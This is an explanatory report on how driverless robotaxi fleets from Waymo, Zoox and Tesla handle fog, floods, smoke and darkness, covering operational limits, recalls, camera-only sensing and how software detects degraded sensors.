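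A low overall crash rate can hide a serious problem in fog. Suppose that 1% of all miles are foggy, and that human drivers crash once per million miles in clear weather and twice per million in fog. Over 100 million miles, they have 99 crashes in clear weather and 2 in fog, for a total of 101. Now suppose that a robotaxi fleet crashes a fifth as often as human drivers in clear weather but ten times as often in fog. Over the same distance, it has about 20 crashes in clear weather and 20 in fog. The fleet has 60% fewer crashes overall, even though it is far more dangerous than human drivers in fog.

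Whether that fleet would be acceptable is partly a moral question. Koopman and Widen imagine a system that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths, and they expect some people to reject it. They want safety to mean meeting several separate constraints, not just having a good average. On that view, a company could not use its record on sunny days to excuse its record in fog. Koopman (2024) also hypothesizes that people will judge each crash by whether they think they would have avoided it themselves. If he is right, a robotaxi that hits something a person would have seen will lose public trust even if its average safety record is excellent.

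Human drivers also make their mistakes separately. If one person drives too fast into fog, the driver behind may still slow down. Cars running the same software share its faults, and Zoox estimated that the smoke defect affected all 105 vehicles in the recall. But a company can fix shared software faster than anyone can correct a bad habit in every human driver. Zoox released an update to every affected car in use on public roads 25 days after the incident.

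### A fleet can decline trips

A robotaxi company can refuse trips in bad weather, while human drivers often set out anyway because they need to get to work. In Austin, officials expect driverless companies to restrict or change their service during a formal flood warning, but not to suspend it for ordinary rain, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin first responders train to handle Tesla Cybercabs as severe weather approaches*.

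Refusing trips prevents many encounters with bad weather, but it doesn't help a passenger when fog forms without warning after the car sets off. Koopman and Widen say that enforcing the domain includes both refusing to start and responding in an acceptably safe way when the car is forced out of the domain. Zoox's repairs after the smoke incident had two similar parts. It first strengthened its measures for keeping cars away from active fires, and then improved the software's ability to detect and respond to smoke.

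Large fleets will also meet rare conditions fairly often. If each of Waymo's 4,488 cars made 20 trips a day, a condition that occurs on one trip in a million would affect the fleet about every 11 days. A person who makes two trips a day would encounter it less than once every 1,300 years.

### What the weak version requires

Neither reply refutes the weak version, which requires a driverless car to cope with any condition that could reasonably arise where it operates. The car can either keep driving at a speed that suits its detection range, or detect that its sensors are too impaired and stop safely.

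Coming to a stop can require much less perception than continuing the trip. On the wet road in the earlier example, a car needs a sensor range of 60 m at 45 mph but less than 5 m at 10 mph, so a car with very poor perception could still move slowly to the kerb from the nearside lane.

Crossing another lane to get there is harder. Traffic moving at 45 mph in that lane gains about 16 m on the slow car every second. If the car takes four seconds to cross, it needs a gap of more than 60 m behind it to avoid making anyone brake, and it must be able to detect a vehicle at that distance. On a wide, fast road, getting out of traffic can therefore require nearly as much sensor capability as ordinary driving. A company could satisfy the weak version more easily by keeping its cars on slower streets until their perception improves.

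"Reasonably" leaves room for disagreement, because someone has to decide which conditions are too rare to count. Koopman and Widen warn that there may be a very large number of extremely rare hazards, in which case no company could identify them all before launch. If so, nobody can prove beforehand that perception is reliable in every condition, even within one city. Koopman and Widen want companies to keep looking for hazards after launch and to correct the system as new ones appear. Bauchwitz's four seasons of data would be a more practical requirement before launch, since an outsider could check whether Waymo had met it, though the car might still not have encountered the worst fog of the decade.

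### Whether the argument is about manual controls

None of the four premises mentions a steering wheel, so the weak version applies equally to a Waymo and a Cybercab. Cars without a wheel may attract more of these objections partly because of the law. Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* explains that Zoox needed federal approval for its design, while Waymo's current fleet did not. Unions and other groups could formally comment on Zoox's application.

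Camera washers also show that the lack of a driver matters more here than the lack of a steering wheel. When dirt covers a camera on an ordinary Tesla, the owner usually wipes it at the next stop, but a robotaxi has no owner on board to do this. Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab has one important piece that AI4 cars might need* reports that an engineering version of the Cybercab had a washer built into its side camera. Tesla has also fitted washers to its Model Y robotaxis, which do have steering wheels.

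ArenaEV's *Tesla’s steering wheel-less Cybercab has a secret* argues that an on-screen slider cannot replace manual controls if a camera is blinded or the computer freezes. Those two failures need different remedies. If the computer froze, a brake pedal might help anyone who could reach it. If glare blinded the camera, the computer would still be working, and a person could help only by noticing the problem and taking over in time. A passenger in the back of a Model Y robotaxi cannot do that, even though the car has a full set of controls.

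A steering wheel would not protect a blind person travelling alone, who could not take over the driving. Strict federal safety monitoring might, if it led the regulator to discover that the cars were failing in fog. The American Council of the Blind (2026) supported Zoox's application on the understanding that the cars would operate under such monitoring.

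## The case for operating only within stated limits

By definition, a Level 4 system only has to be competent inside its operational design domain, so a company that runs a Level 4 fleet does not have to show that its cars can drive in all conditions. Defenders of driverless fleets who make this argument accept that fog or flooding can defeat the sensors. They ask the company to define the domain properly, keep its cars inside it, and bring them to a safe stop if conditions change too fast. On this view, a robotaxi company that keeps its cars in the depot during a storm has not failed, just as an airline has not failed when it cancels flights before a hurricane. When Waymo stopped its San Francisco Bay Area service ahead of a storm in November 2026, it wrote that "operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads" (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco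 storms*, 2026).

Limits let a company start with what its cars already do well. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, describes how the company validates its system in each new area before running driverless cars there, and expands step by step.

A weather limit in a permit works only if someone turns it into numbers, compares the weather with those numbers, and gets every car off the road in time.

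### Turning a domain into numbers

California's regulations define a domain by its geographic area, road types, speed range, weather, daylight and any other constraints. Two standards, the international ISO 34503 and Britain's PAS 1883, provide a more detailed checklist. Both divide a domain into scenery (such as roads and junctions), environmental conditions (such as rain, fog, smoke and light) and dynamic elements (the traffic and the car's own speed).

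A checklist item is a usable limit only if it has a threshold. "Rain" is too vague to enforce, but anyone with a rain gauge can check "no more than 10 mm an hour".

The right threshold depends on the road. By the earlier formula, a car on a wet surface needs 60 m to stop from 45 mph and 21 m from 25 mph. Suppose a company's tests show that its sensors detect a pedestrian in dark clothing at half the reported visibility. The car then needs visibility of 120 m on a 45 mph road but only 42 m on a 25 mph street, before any safety margin. In fog with 100 m visibility, it could drive on the 25 mph street but not the 45 mph road.

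A car might cope with steady rain at noon and with a dry night, but not with steady rain at night, when droplets blur a camera image that is already noisy. Separate limits for rain and darkness would still allow the car to drive in both at once, so a careful company also sets limits for combinations of conditions. Testing them is a lot of work, because five levels each of rain, fog, light and speed make 625 combinations.

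A geofence can also change with the weather. The company draws the outer boundary once, from its maps and testing, and then removes roads as conditions get worse. Removing the fastest roads first makes sense, but it can make trips much longer. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour*, describes a passenger whose Cybercab went far out of its way to avoid the highway. Other riders said that Tesla's cars also avoid level crossings, which would explain why this one followed a railway line south until it reached a bridge. This explanation comes from riders and the news site Electrek, and Tesla has not confirmed it. If it is right, two individually sensible limits together added an hour to the trip, giving the weather more time to change before the passenger arrived.

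### What Waymo's permit covers

Waymo's domain in California is far wider than one might guess from these examples. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved the current version in November 2025, with weather terms that had not changed since March. These terms apply to both Waymo's Jaguars and its newer Ojai vehicle. The table compares the approved domain with how Waymo has operated.

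| Condition | Domain approved in California | Waymo's practice |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | All rain | Slows as rain gets heavier; pauses service for some storms; has avoided more flood-prone fast roads since April 2026 |
| Fog | All fog | Slows as fog gets denser |
| Snow and ice | No driverless operation with widespread accumulation on the road | Still testing in snow in November 2026 |
| Hours | All times of day and night | May restrict service at certain times |
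| Freeways | Included, at all speed limits | None since November 2026, after the DMV barred its cars from California's freeways |

The approved domain has no figures for rainfall, visibility or snow depth. It uses the word "widespread" where a stricter specification would give a number, which leaves Waymo to judge whether a few icy bends count as widespread.

The snow limit also concerns snow that has settled on the road. As worded, it would let a car drive through heavy snow that melts when it lands, even though the falling flakes would impair its cameras and lidar. The limit may have more to do with grip and hidden lane markings than with sensors.

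Waymo relies on a gradual response to fog and rain instead of a cut-off. It says its cars tend to slow down as fog thickens, which helps them respond to other traffic that has also slowed. That is a reasonable aim, but a car must match its speed to its own detection range to stop in time, whether or not the drivers around it have slowed down.

Waymo's stated domain includes all fog, so nobody could show that a car had broken its weather limits by driving in fog, only that it had driven badly there. The limits that matter from day to day are the narrower ones that Waymo sets for itself. In its filing, Waymo reserves the right to change operating parameters, including the area served, for some or all of its cars at any time. This lets the company respond quickly to weather, but it also makes the stated domain a poor guide to what the cars will do in heavy rain on a given day.

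A company may also operate in a snowy city before its cars can handle snow. Waymo launched in Denver in September 2026 but was still testing its vehicles in winter conditions two months later, according to the Los Angeles Times, which also reported that Waymo built the Ojai to perform better in adverse conditions. If Waymo keeps its Denver service off snowy roads until it finishes that testing, it will be operating within its limits, but riders will lose the service on many of the days when they least want to drive.

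### Acting on a forecast

A weather limit needs a clear trigger for suspending service, such as an official warning. On 25 December 2025, Waymo paused its Bay Area service because of a flash flood warning from the National Weather Service, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. An official warning is convenient because the company doesn't have to defend the decision, and anyone can check whether it acted.

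Waymo uses several inputs, including official warnings, but they didn't prevent a storm from stranding some of its cars in San Francisco on 18 November 2026. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026, in Spanish) reports that the company had monitored the storm for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road, but did not pause the service until about 11 a.m. By the mayor's count, at least five Waymos were stranded on flooded streets. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* describes one of them blocking traffic at a junction and another disabled beside a freeway.

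Rainfall would have been a misleading measure that day. Downtown San Francisco received 58.7 mm, the most for that date since 1918, but this averages less than 2.5 mm an hour over 24 hours. Intense bursts in the morning overwhelmed the drains and caused the damage. A limit on the day's average rainfall would have left the cars running, and Waymo could not have used even an hourly limit to identify which streets had adequate drains.

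Waymo acted much sooner the next time. Five days later, at 4 a.m. on Monday 23 November, it stopped its whole Bay Area service ahead of the storms expected in Thanksgiving week. WSB Radio's *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area ahead of stormy Thanksgiving* (2026) gives the company's reasons as forecasts of a severe atmospheric river (a long band of very moist air), exceptionally high tides and public safety advisories. Waymo presumably had few trips to interrupt at 4 a.m.

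World Journal's *感恩節風暴逼近 Waymo暫停灣區服務*, a Chinese-language report drawing on the San Francisco Chronicle, noted that by then forecasters expected less rain and wind than the mayor had first warned of. They predicted moderate rain on Tuesday and Wednesday, with gusts of 30 to 40 mph. But the tides were still expected to be among the highest on record, and the mayor warned that they could flood low-lying streets even with little or no rain. A company that monitored only rain might therefore have kept its cars running despite the flood risk.

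The early pause is the best example of limits working as their supporters intend, since a car in a depot can't block a flooded junction. It is weaker evidence that Waymo would reliably have made this decision alone, because the mayor's office had discussed the forecast with the company for days and pictures of its stranded cars were less than a week old.

Bringing the cars in takes planning. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, the company told its cars to pull over and park, then returned them to its depots in waves to avoid adding to the congestion. A power cut doesn't impair sensors, so parking was easier than it would be in fog, but the time needed to bring the cars in would be calculated in much the same way. If 300 cars are out and the depots can take in 10 a minute, the last car waits half an hour.

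The company also has to decide when to resume service. During the November flood, Waymo told riders that service would return "when road conditions improve and the forecast looks clear", as Engadget reported, and it resumed the next morning. Requiring both conditions is sensible because water can stay on a road long after the rain stops, and a clear street doesn't help much if another storm is an hour away. But the statement again included no numbers for either condition.

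Waymo's freeway driving shows how hard it is to judge whether a problem has been fixed. In May 2026 the company paused freeway driving while it improved how its cars handle construction zones, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). In June it recalled 3,871 vehicles because their software could let them enter such zones, as NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) records. The cars were back on freeways by November, when California's DMV banned them from the state's freeways after a series of incidents. In one, three Waymos entered an active construction zone, so the DMV evidently didn't consider the problem fixed.

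### When a limit fails on the road

In 2026, Waymo and Zoox each recalled their driverless vehicles after one of them drove into a hazard that it should have avoided.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reports that on 20 April an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit came to a flooded stretch it could not safely cross. The car detected water that might be too deep and slowed down, but still drove into it. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid* (2026) says this happened in San Antonio. Waymo concluded that on faster roads its cars might slow but not stop for such water, and that the defect affected all 3,791 vehicles using the fifth and sixth generations of its system.

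The car had detected the possible flood, so perception wasn't the main failure. The software responded by slowing down, as it does in thickening fog. Slowing down helps when the car only needs more time to stop, but driving into deep water is dangerous even at low speed.

Waymo's first remedy was to tighten its limits. On the day of the event, it used weather-related controls and map changes to keep all 3,791 affected cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. This speed is an advantage of a centrally run fleet. Waymo could change the rules for every car because it owned them all, whereas no authority could persuade that many private drivers to avoid flooded roads by the evening.

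The restriction made a car less likely to encounter a flood, but a car that encountered one anyway still had to respond correctly. In a letter dated 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted that Waymo was still developing the final remedy and required an amended report describing it.

Later that month, a storm in Atlanta tested the interim restrictions. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) reports that a 20-minute commute took Rachael Knudsen, a videographer at the newspaper, two and a half hours. Her Waymo first got stuck in a flooded church car park, where it had tried to pull over for safety. It then drove into a flooded road at normal speed. Finally, it stopped in water under a bridge, in the right-hand lane, while cars were getting through in the shallower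 left-hand lane.

Knudsen was surprised that the car couldn't sense the water ahead, but a passenger can't tell whether a car failed to detect water or detected it and kept going. The recall concerned faster roads, and her account doesn't give the speed limits, so the restrictions may not have covered her route, in which case they worked as written but were too narrow.

Waymo told the newspaper that the storm was unpredicted and that the streets flooded before the National Weather Service issued a flash flood advisory. It did not answer when asked how a car would respond to a flood that no weather forecast would predict, such as one from a burst water main. Waymo suspended service in Atlanta and five other southern cities, partly because forecasters expected more heavy rain, according to the Miami Herald's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*. The suspension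 may well have prevented further incidents, but it came too late for Knudsen.

Zoox recalled 105 vehicles because their software could fail to detect heavy smoke and let a car enter an area of low visibility, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026). Zoox had been running the affected software since 23 April, 58 days before one of its cars drove into a fire scene.

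Zoox's interim remedy, stronger measures for keeping its cars away from active fires, only helps with fires that the company knows about. If a robotaxi reaches a fire before a dispatcher logs it, the car has only its own sensors to go on. The cars therefore also needed the software update that Zoox released on 15 July. The lack of similar events in Zoox's records is only mildly reassuring, since a fleet of about a hundred cars encounters few fires.

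The two companies' cars had different defects, but both companies first kept the cars away from the hazard while engineers worked on the software. That is a good temporary measure, but they each decided that the cars also needed to handle the hazard itself.

### Seventeen minutes in fog

A simple calculation shows when a fleet can rely on leaving before the weather arrives. The time that a car spends in bad weather is

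time exposed = time left in the trip + time to return − warning time

or zero if the warning is long enough.

Suppose each car in a fleet has 12 minutes left in its trip when the company learns that fog is coming, and then needs 15 minutes to return to the depot. Every car can finish normally if the company has 27 minutes' warning. If the fog arrives in 10 minutes, each car spends 17 minutes driving in it, the first 2 with a passenger on board and the other 15 empty.

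The averages don't show the worst cases. If a fog warning comes just after a car has begun a 40-minute trip across the city, the car will carry its passenger through fog for half an hour, even if the company immediately refuses all new bookings.

Getting more warning is difficult. If a fog bank is moving inland at 10 mph, the fleet has to detect it about 1.7 miles away to get 10 minutes' warning, and 4.5 miles away to get 27 minutes. Weather stations or other cars in the fleet might detect it at those distances. But on calm, clear nights fog often forms in place as the ground cools, so a whole neighbourhood can lose visibility without a fog bank approaching.

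The company could act on a forecast instead, but this would cause false alarms. If it paused the service whenever there was a one-in-five chance of dense fog, the fog would not appear four times out of five. Many of the people it turned away would travel with human drivers, who also see badly in fog. After Knudsen's third stop in Atlanta, an Uber driver picked her up. If the robotaxis are safer than human drivers even in thin fog, a very cautious limit could make a city's roads more dangerous while improving the company's own record.

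The company could cut some of the 27 minutes. Cars could park near the passenger's destination instead of driving back, which saves most of the 15 minutes if there are legal spaces. On mornings when fog is likely, the company could accept only short trips close to a depot. It could also end trips early, so that every car parks within about three minutes of the warning, before the fog arrives.

Ending trips early protects the car better than the passenger, who may be left in an unfamiliar place, miles from home, as visibility falls. Waymo's staff can arrange a replacement ride after an interrupted trip, but the replacement is another Waymo, and in this case the company has just taken all of them off the road.

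The cars have to handle whatever the warning doesn't cover. For those 17 minutes, each car must detect that its sensor range has shrunk, slow down to match, and find somewhere safe to stop if slowing down isn't enough. Waymo accepts this in its filing, which describes a system that can reach a minimal risk condition if a car meets conditions outside its operating limits. Fog also affects the whole fleet at once, so hundreds of cars may need to pull over, and perhaps need help from the same remote staff, in the same few minutes.

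## The case that cameras and software can cover the conditions

Fog on the way back to the depot matters much less if a car can drive safely in it. Tesla, whose robotaxis detect the road with cameras alone, has made broad claims about what its software can handle. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to the company, lists 15 of them. In one, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied to a post that said the software struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, writing that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". In another, Tesla wrote that the software "can drive in whiteout conditions".

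The letter concerns FSD (Supervised), the driver-assistance system in private cars. Such a system can "operate" in fog even if its driver has to prevent a crash every few miles, so even if both statements are true, they are weak evidence about driverless cars. NHTSA asked Tesla whether each claim was accurate and whether it implied more capability than the system has, as part of an investigation that includes nine crashes in reduced visibility.

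Tesla's driverless cars also rely on cameras and software, and the case for doing so is stronger than these posts suggest.

### The argument for cameras alone

The argument starts from the fact that people drive by sight. Engineers designed road signs, lane markings, brake lights and traffic signals for human eyes. If a person can drive down a street by sight alone, the light reaching the car must contain enough information to drive on, and the remaining problem is writing software to interpret it. Cameras can also cover every direction at once, without tiring as a driver does.

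Software learns from examples to interpret images, and Tesla can collect a huge number of examples from its customers' cars. In a post that NHTSA quotes, the company said that its global fleet covers half a million miles every 3.5 minutes. That is about 206 million miles a day, presumably including miles that people drove themselves. At that rate, the fleet would encounter a once-in-10-million-miles event about 20 times a day. The company concluded that FSD can "react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare".

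That conclusion goes too far, because Tesla learns from a strange scenario only if people or software pick out the useful recordings and train on them. Still, a company with millions of cars on the road will record far more fog, low sun and odd obstacles than one with a few thousand robotaxis.

Readings from extra sensors can also conflict with the camera images. For example, radar might pick up a strong echo from an overhead sign while the camera shows an empty road. If the software relies on the radar, the car brakes unnecessarily and someone may hit it from behind. If engineers program the software to ignore such echoes, it may also ignore a stopped lorry. Musk has argued that conflicts like this make a car less safe, and Tesla moved to a camera-only system in 2021.

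The last part of the argument is that a car with fewer kinds of sensor is simpler, and cheaper to build and maintain. If the software has to handle every emergency anyway, a steering wheel and pedals add parts but little safety, and a passenger could grab the wheel at the wrong moment. Musk said in November 2026 that Tesla also plans a larger Model Y without manual controls, Teslarati reported.

Cheaper robotaxis could save lives because a company could put more of them on the road. Suppose a camera-only robotaxi has 40% fewer crashes per mile than a human driver, and one with lidar and radar has 60% fewer. If a company can afford three camera-only cars for every one with lidar and radar, the camera-only fleet prevents twice as many crashes, assuming every car replaces the same amount of human driving. These numbers are invented, and the result depends on the cost difference being that large.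 But someone can accept that lidar makes each car safer and still prefer cameras for this reason.

### What photon counting can recover

Tesla proposes to handle glare and darkness with a technique it calls direct photon counting, which a company representative mentioned on the earnings call for the first quarter of 2025. NHTSA has since asked Tesla to provide a technical description, list the cars that have it, and explain how much it reduces problems such as glare. Few details are public, but the way digital cameras work suggests what the technique probably involves.

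A pixel's raw reading is roughly proportional to the number of photons it collected. A typical sensor might record this on a scale of 4,096 steps. The camera's ordinary processing then fills in colours, smooths out noise, adjusts the brightness and reduces the result to 256 steps per colour, which is enough for a picture meant for people. Software that reads the raw values avoids losing detail in this processing. The name "photon counting" is slightly misleading if, as seems likely, the sensors are ordinary ones that don't register individual photons.

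The benefit of using raw data is easiest to see with glare. Suppose the processing turns every raw reading above 3,500 into pure white. A pedestrian with a reading of 3,600 against a bright road at 3,900 disappears from the finished picture, but the raw data still contains the difference of 300. If the sun is strong enough to fill the pixels, however, the pedestrian and the road both have the maximum reading of 4,095, and the raw data doesn't contain a difference either.

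Raw data can also help in the dark. Suppose a grey animal has a reading of 44 and the tarmac around it has a reading of 40. If processing divided the scale evenly into 256 steps, both readings would fall in the same step and the animal would be lost. Real cameras keep more steps for dark tones, so they would lose less. Raw data still contains random noise, though. If each unit were one photon, a reading of 40 would vary by about 6 from one exposure to the next, which is more than the difference between the animal and the road. The software would have to average over many pixels, and a small animal doesn't cover many.

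Fog is different because it scatters light on its way to the lens. A photon from the haze and a photon from a pedestrian's coat add the same amount to a pixel's reading, and the raw data doesn't distinguish them. Software can make the picture look clearer by estimating the haze and subtracting it, but the random variation that the haze added remains.

The coat from the earlier example, 60 m away in fog with 50 m visibility, has between 1% and 2% contrast left. If the fog behind it gives each pixel 10,000 photons, the coat gives about 140 fewer. Each pixel's count varies by about 100 photons, but averaging over 100 pixels cuts that to 10, so good software might still find the coat. If visibility falls to 30 m, the difference shrinks to about 12 photons, and the coat is nearly impossible to distinguish from noise even after averaging. Real fog is also patchy, and a slightly darker patch could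 look just like the coat.

Better software can extend a camera's range in fog, up to a point. Beyond that, a camera-only car has to slow down, as a sensible person would. NHTSA asked Tesla for the maximum distances at which its system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. Those distances would be much better evidence than a claim about "all conditions", because anyone could compare them with the distance the car needs to stop.

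### Grey kittens and service hours

Tesla has been more cautious with its driverless cars than Musk's post suggests. Until 4 May 2026, its unsupervised rides in Austin typically ended in mid-afternoon, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Robotaxi service in Austin achieves monumental new accomplishment* (2026). In early September, the service ran from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. in six cities, including Austin and Dallas. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said all-night service would come in the "next month or so", once the next part of its v15 software was ready. Riders asked why the software had to change if the cars already drove in the dark, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Robotaxi will be a 24/7 service* (2026).

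On 3 October, Musk announced that Tesla's Austin service would close at 11 p.m. instead of 10 p.m. He said it still closed at night because Tesla was "literally trying to avoid grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark" (quoted in Potter, *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*). Dallas kept its 10 p.m. closing time for the moment. By 17 October, Austin's Cybercabs were running until midnight, according to *Tesla estende Cybercab até meia-noite em Austin* (Rockweew, 2026).

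On 11 November, 39 days after the remark about kittens, Tesla announced that its robotaxis now ran 24 hours a day in all eight of its driverless cities, including Austin and Dallas. Amar Ujala (2026), a Hindi newspaper, says that the change followed a software upgrade, which fits Elluswamy's plan. But the hours may also have depended on how many cars Tesla had, since TecnoAndroid's *Tesla Cybercab ad Austin* links the earlier move to 11 p.m. with the arrival of more than a hundred new Cybercabs.

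It is hard to judge how much confidence the new hours reflect. Tesla Mag's *Le Robotaxi de Tesla roule désormais 24 heures sur 24* (2026) points out that Tesla's announcement didn't say how many cars would run at night, or whether all of them would do so without an employee on board. The wording would fit a few cars on well-lit streets as well as it would fit the whole fleet. Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) gives slightly more detail for Dallas, saying that Model Ys there have run around the clock since 11 November with nobody in the driver's seat.

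Whether the Cybercabs also run all night is unclear. The announcement did not exclude them, and riders book them through the same app. But when Cybercab rides opened in Dallas on 19 November, Teslarati described the Cybercab's hours as still "expanding toward 24/7 coverage" and said Model Ys already ran 24 hours a day in eight cities. The safest reading is that Model Ys run all night in both cities and Austin's Cybercabs run at least until midnight.

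The two vehicles have the same kind of sensors, so if Tesla does treat them differently at night, the reason may not be a limit on what the cameras can detect. For example, Tesla might want a car that an employee can drive away if it gets stuck.

A kitten also stands in for anything small and dull-coloured on a dark road, such as a shredded tyre or a person's arm. Musk's remark means that Tesla was restricting its operational design domain by time of day because of what its cameras might miss, which is what people who favour stated limits want companies to do. It doesn't mean that the cars were likely to hit pedestrians, since a standing adult is many times larger than a kitten.

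Tesla's *FSD Supervised Rideshare Terms of Service*, which cover its rides with a human driver, also let it cancel a trip because of weather. Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026) warns that air may keep flowing through the cabin after the climate system appears to be off, "to help maintain visibility for Cybercab". This is probably meant to stop the glass in front of the cameras from misting up, since software can't do much with images obscured by condensation.

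### Objections from companies that use lidar

Musk called lidar "a fool's errand" in 2019 and said anyone relying on it was "doomed". Waymo now runs thousands of driverless cars that rely on it. Its sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, according to Potter. Potter also quotes Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov, who argues that camera-only systems have a "safety curve that flattens out way too early". He means that they stop getting safer even with more miles, data and training.

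Dolgov works for a competitor, and the quotation comes without data. But there is a good physical reason to expect the curve to flatten in fog and darkness, because no amount of training helps if the signal from a pedestrian is weaker than the noise. It is less obvious why the curve would flatten in clear daylight. A camera-only fleet could therefore keep improving on average for a long time while making little progress in the worst conditions.

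Lidar can help detect the kitten because it supplies its own light and measures shape, so the kitten doesn't have to differ in colour from the road. A car needs 21 m to stop from 25 mph on a wet road. At that distance, a lidar scanning in steps of a tenth of a degree could place up to about 18 points on an animal 20 cm long and 12 cm tall. That is enough to show that something is there, though it may not be enough to tell a kitten from a plastic bag.

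Musk replies that cameras have good night vision if the software works directly from photon counts. This is a reasonable hope for streets with some lighting. Potter treats the claim as a statement of what the software could achieve under ideal conditions, and Musk made it in the same week he was keeping the Austin fleet off the road after 11 p.m. Since then, Tesla's best answer has been its all-night service, though how good an answer that is will depend on how many cars run at night and what crashes they have.

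Tesla's point about conflicting sensors has some experimental support, since a blocked camera made the lidar-and-radar detectors in Park and colleagues' tests perform worse. But a car with only that camera would have had no other sensor to rely on. The same tests showed that engineers can reduce the problem of conflicting sensors through training, without removing the extra sensors.

The cost argument has weakened since 2019. Rivian, an American electric-car maker, says that lidar now costs "a few hundred dollars" per vehicle. If a Cybercab needed four units at $300 each, they would add $1,200, or 4% of its $29,990 price. The true figure would be higher, because robotaxis may need better lidars than private cars do, and Tesla would also have to pay for radars, installation and extra computing. Even so, the total is unlikely to be large enough to make a company choose between one car with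 lidar and three without.

Tesla's engineers may have had doubts about going without radar. During NHTSA's investigation, the company handed over an internal document called "Radar Saves Us", and NHTSA has asked for everything connected with it. The agency thinks the document is relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The title suggests such doubts, but NHTSA doesn't say in its letter what the document concludes. It could describe a few individual cases or an argument that Tesla later rejected.

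### Private Cybercabs

In November 2026, Tesla began inviting selected customers to buy a Cybercab for their own use, with the first deliveries due in December. Owners using FSD (Supervised) decide whether the weather is too bad to drive, and Tesla's terms make them responsible for using it only when it is safe. With a private Cybercab, Tesla has most of that power. The contract lets the company restrict or disable the car in bad weather, according to Autotypos' *Cybercab*, a Greek report. *Possedere Tesla Cybercab sarà un’impresa* (2026), an Italian report, adds that Tesla can control the car remotely or put it into a safe state. The owner can still choose to stay at home, but can't overrule Tesla if it blocks a trip. If Tesla allows the trip, the owner has to trust that someone has checked the forecast, because Tesla's right to stop the car in fog doesn't oblige it to do so. *Tesla's Cybercab*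 (Muller, 2026) reports that owners must buy their own insurance although Tesla's software does all the driving, and that nobody has settled how to divide liability for a crash.

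## Whether the car detects that it can no longer see well enough

A driverless car has to measure how well its own sensors are working, which engineers call degradation detection. A weather forecast isn't enough, because it covers a whole district for hours at a time, and a car can drive into glare or fog within seconds.

Ideally, the car would work out how far away it can currently detect a pedestrian in dark clothing. If that distance were 30 m, the car could hold its speed to about 30 mph and still stop in time. No sensor measures this distance directly, so engineers rely on several indirect signs.

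### How software checks the sensors

The simplest check is for dirt on the lens. When a car moves, nearly everything in its cameras' images moves too, but a splash of mud stays in the same place. Software can compare images over several seconds, mark the patches that don't change, run a washer or heater, and check again. This works poorly at a red light, because the whole scene stands still. It also can't detect fog, because fog isn't on the lens.

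An image-quality classifier can detect fog. It is a neural network, software that learns from examples, trained on thousands of recorded images that people have labelled as clear, foggy, dirty or full of glare. It gives each new image a score, and the car treats the image as degraded if the score passes a threshold. But the labels describe how an image looks to a person, which may not match how well the car's detection software works on it. A hazy image may still have enough contrast for that software to detect a lorry, while a dark street may look normal in an image even though a pedestrian is too faint to detect. Developers can instead label each image by whether the detection software missed something in it, but they need another source, such as lidar, to establish what was there.

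A car with several kinds of sensor can also compare their readings as it drives. Suppose radar tracks a vehicle 80 m ahead for two seconds and the camera detects nothing there. A single mismatch might be a radar echo from a drain cover, but if the camera misses five radar targets in a row, fog or glare is a more likely explanation. In heavy rain or wet snow, though, all the sensors can weaken together and their readings can still agree.

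Comparing images from cameras with overlapping views helps to reveal mud on one lens. It helps much less in fog, because the fog obscures both views and both cameras are likely to miss the same pedestrian.

Another method compares the expected detection range with the actual one. Suppose a map includes a road sign that the fleet's cameras normally detect from 150 m away. If a car detects it only at 50 m, something has shortened its range. The software can also count the mapped signs it misses, but this takes longer where signs are sparse. If they stand 100 m apart, a car traveling at 45 mph takes 10 seconds to get from the first missed sign to the third. Signs are also large and reflective, so the car has to assume a shorter range for pedestrians.

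Having more sensors doesn't guarantee that any of these checks will work, as Zoox's smoke recall showed.

### Why a network can be confident and wrong

Detection software usually attaches a confidence score to each result, so a car could in principle slow down whenever its scores fell. But the scores can stay high when the results are wrong.

In a typical network, the last step turns a raw score for each possible answer into a percentage, and the percentages add up to 100. The share for answer i is

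pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σ e^(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the raw score for that answer and the sum runs over all the answers. Suppose that for one patch of an image the raw scores are 6 for empty road, 2 for a post and 1 for a pedestrian. Empty road then gets about 98%. That figure measures how far empty road is ahead of the other two answers. It doesn't measure whether the image resembles anything in the training data.

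Fog can cause this error. The software learns to raise the pedestrian score when an image contains features such as the outline of a head or legs. Fog hides those features and leaves an even grey patch, much like the empty roads in the training images. The software can therefore give the same confident output for an empty road and for one where fog hides a pedestrian.

Developers test whether confidence scores are calibrated, meaning that about 98% of the results with a score of 98% should be correct. But this is an average, so it can hide poor accuracy in rare weather. If 1% of the test images with that score are foggy, the software could be right 98.5% of the time in clear images and only 50% of the time in fog, and still average about 98%.

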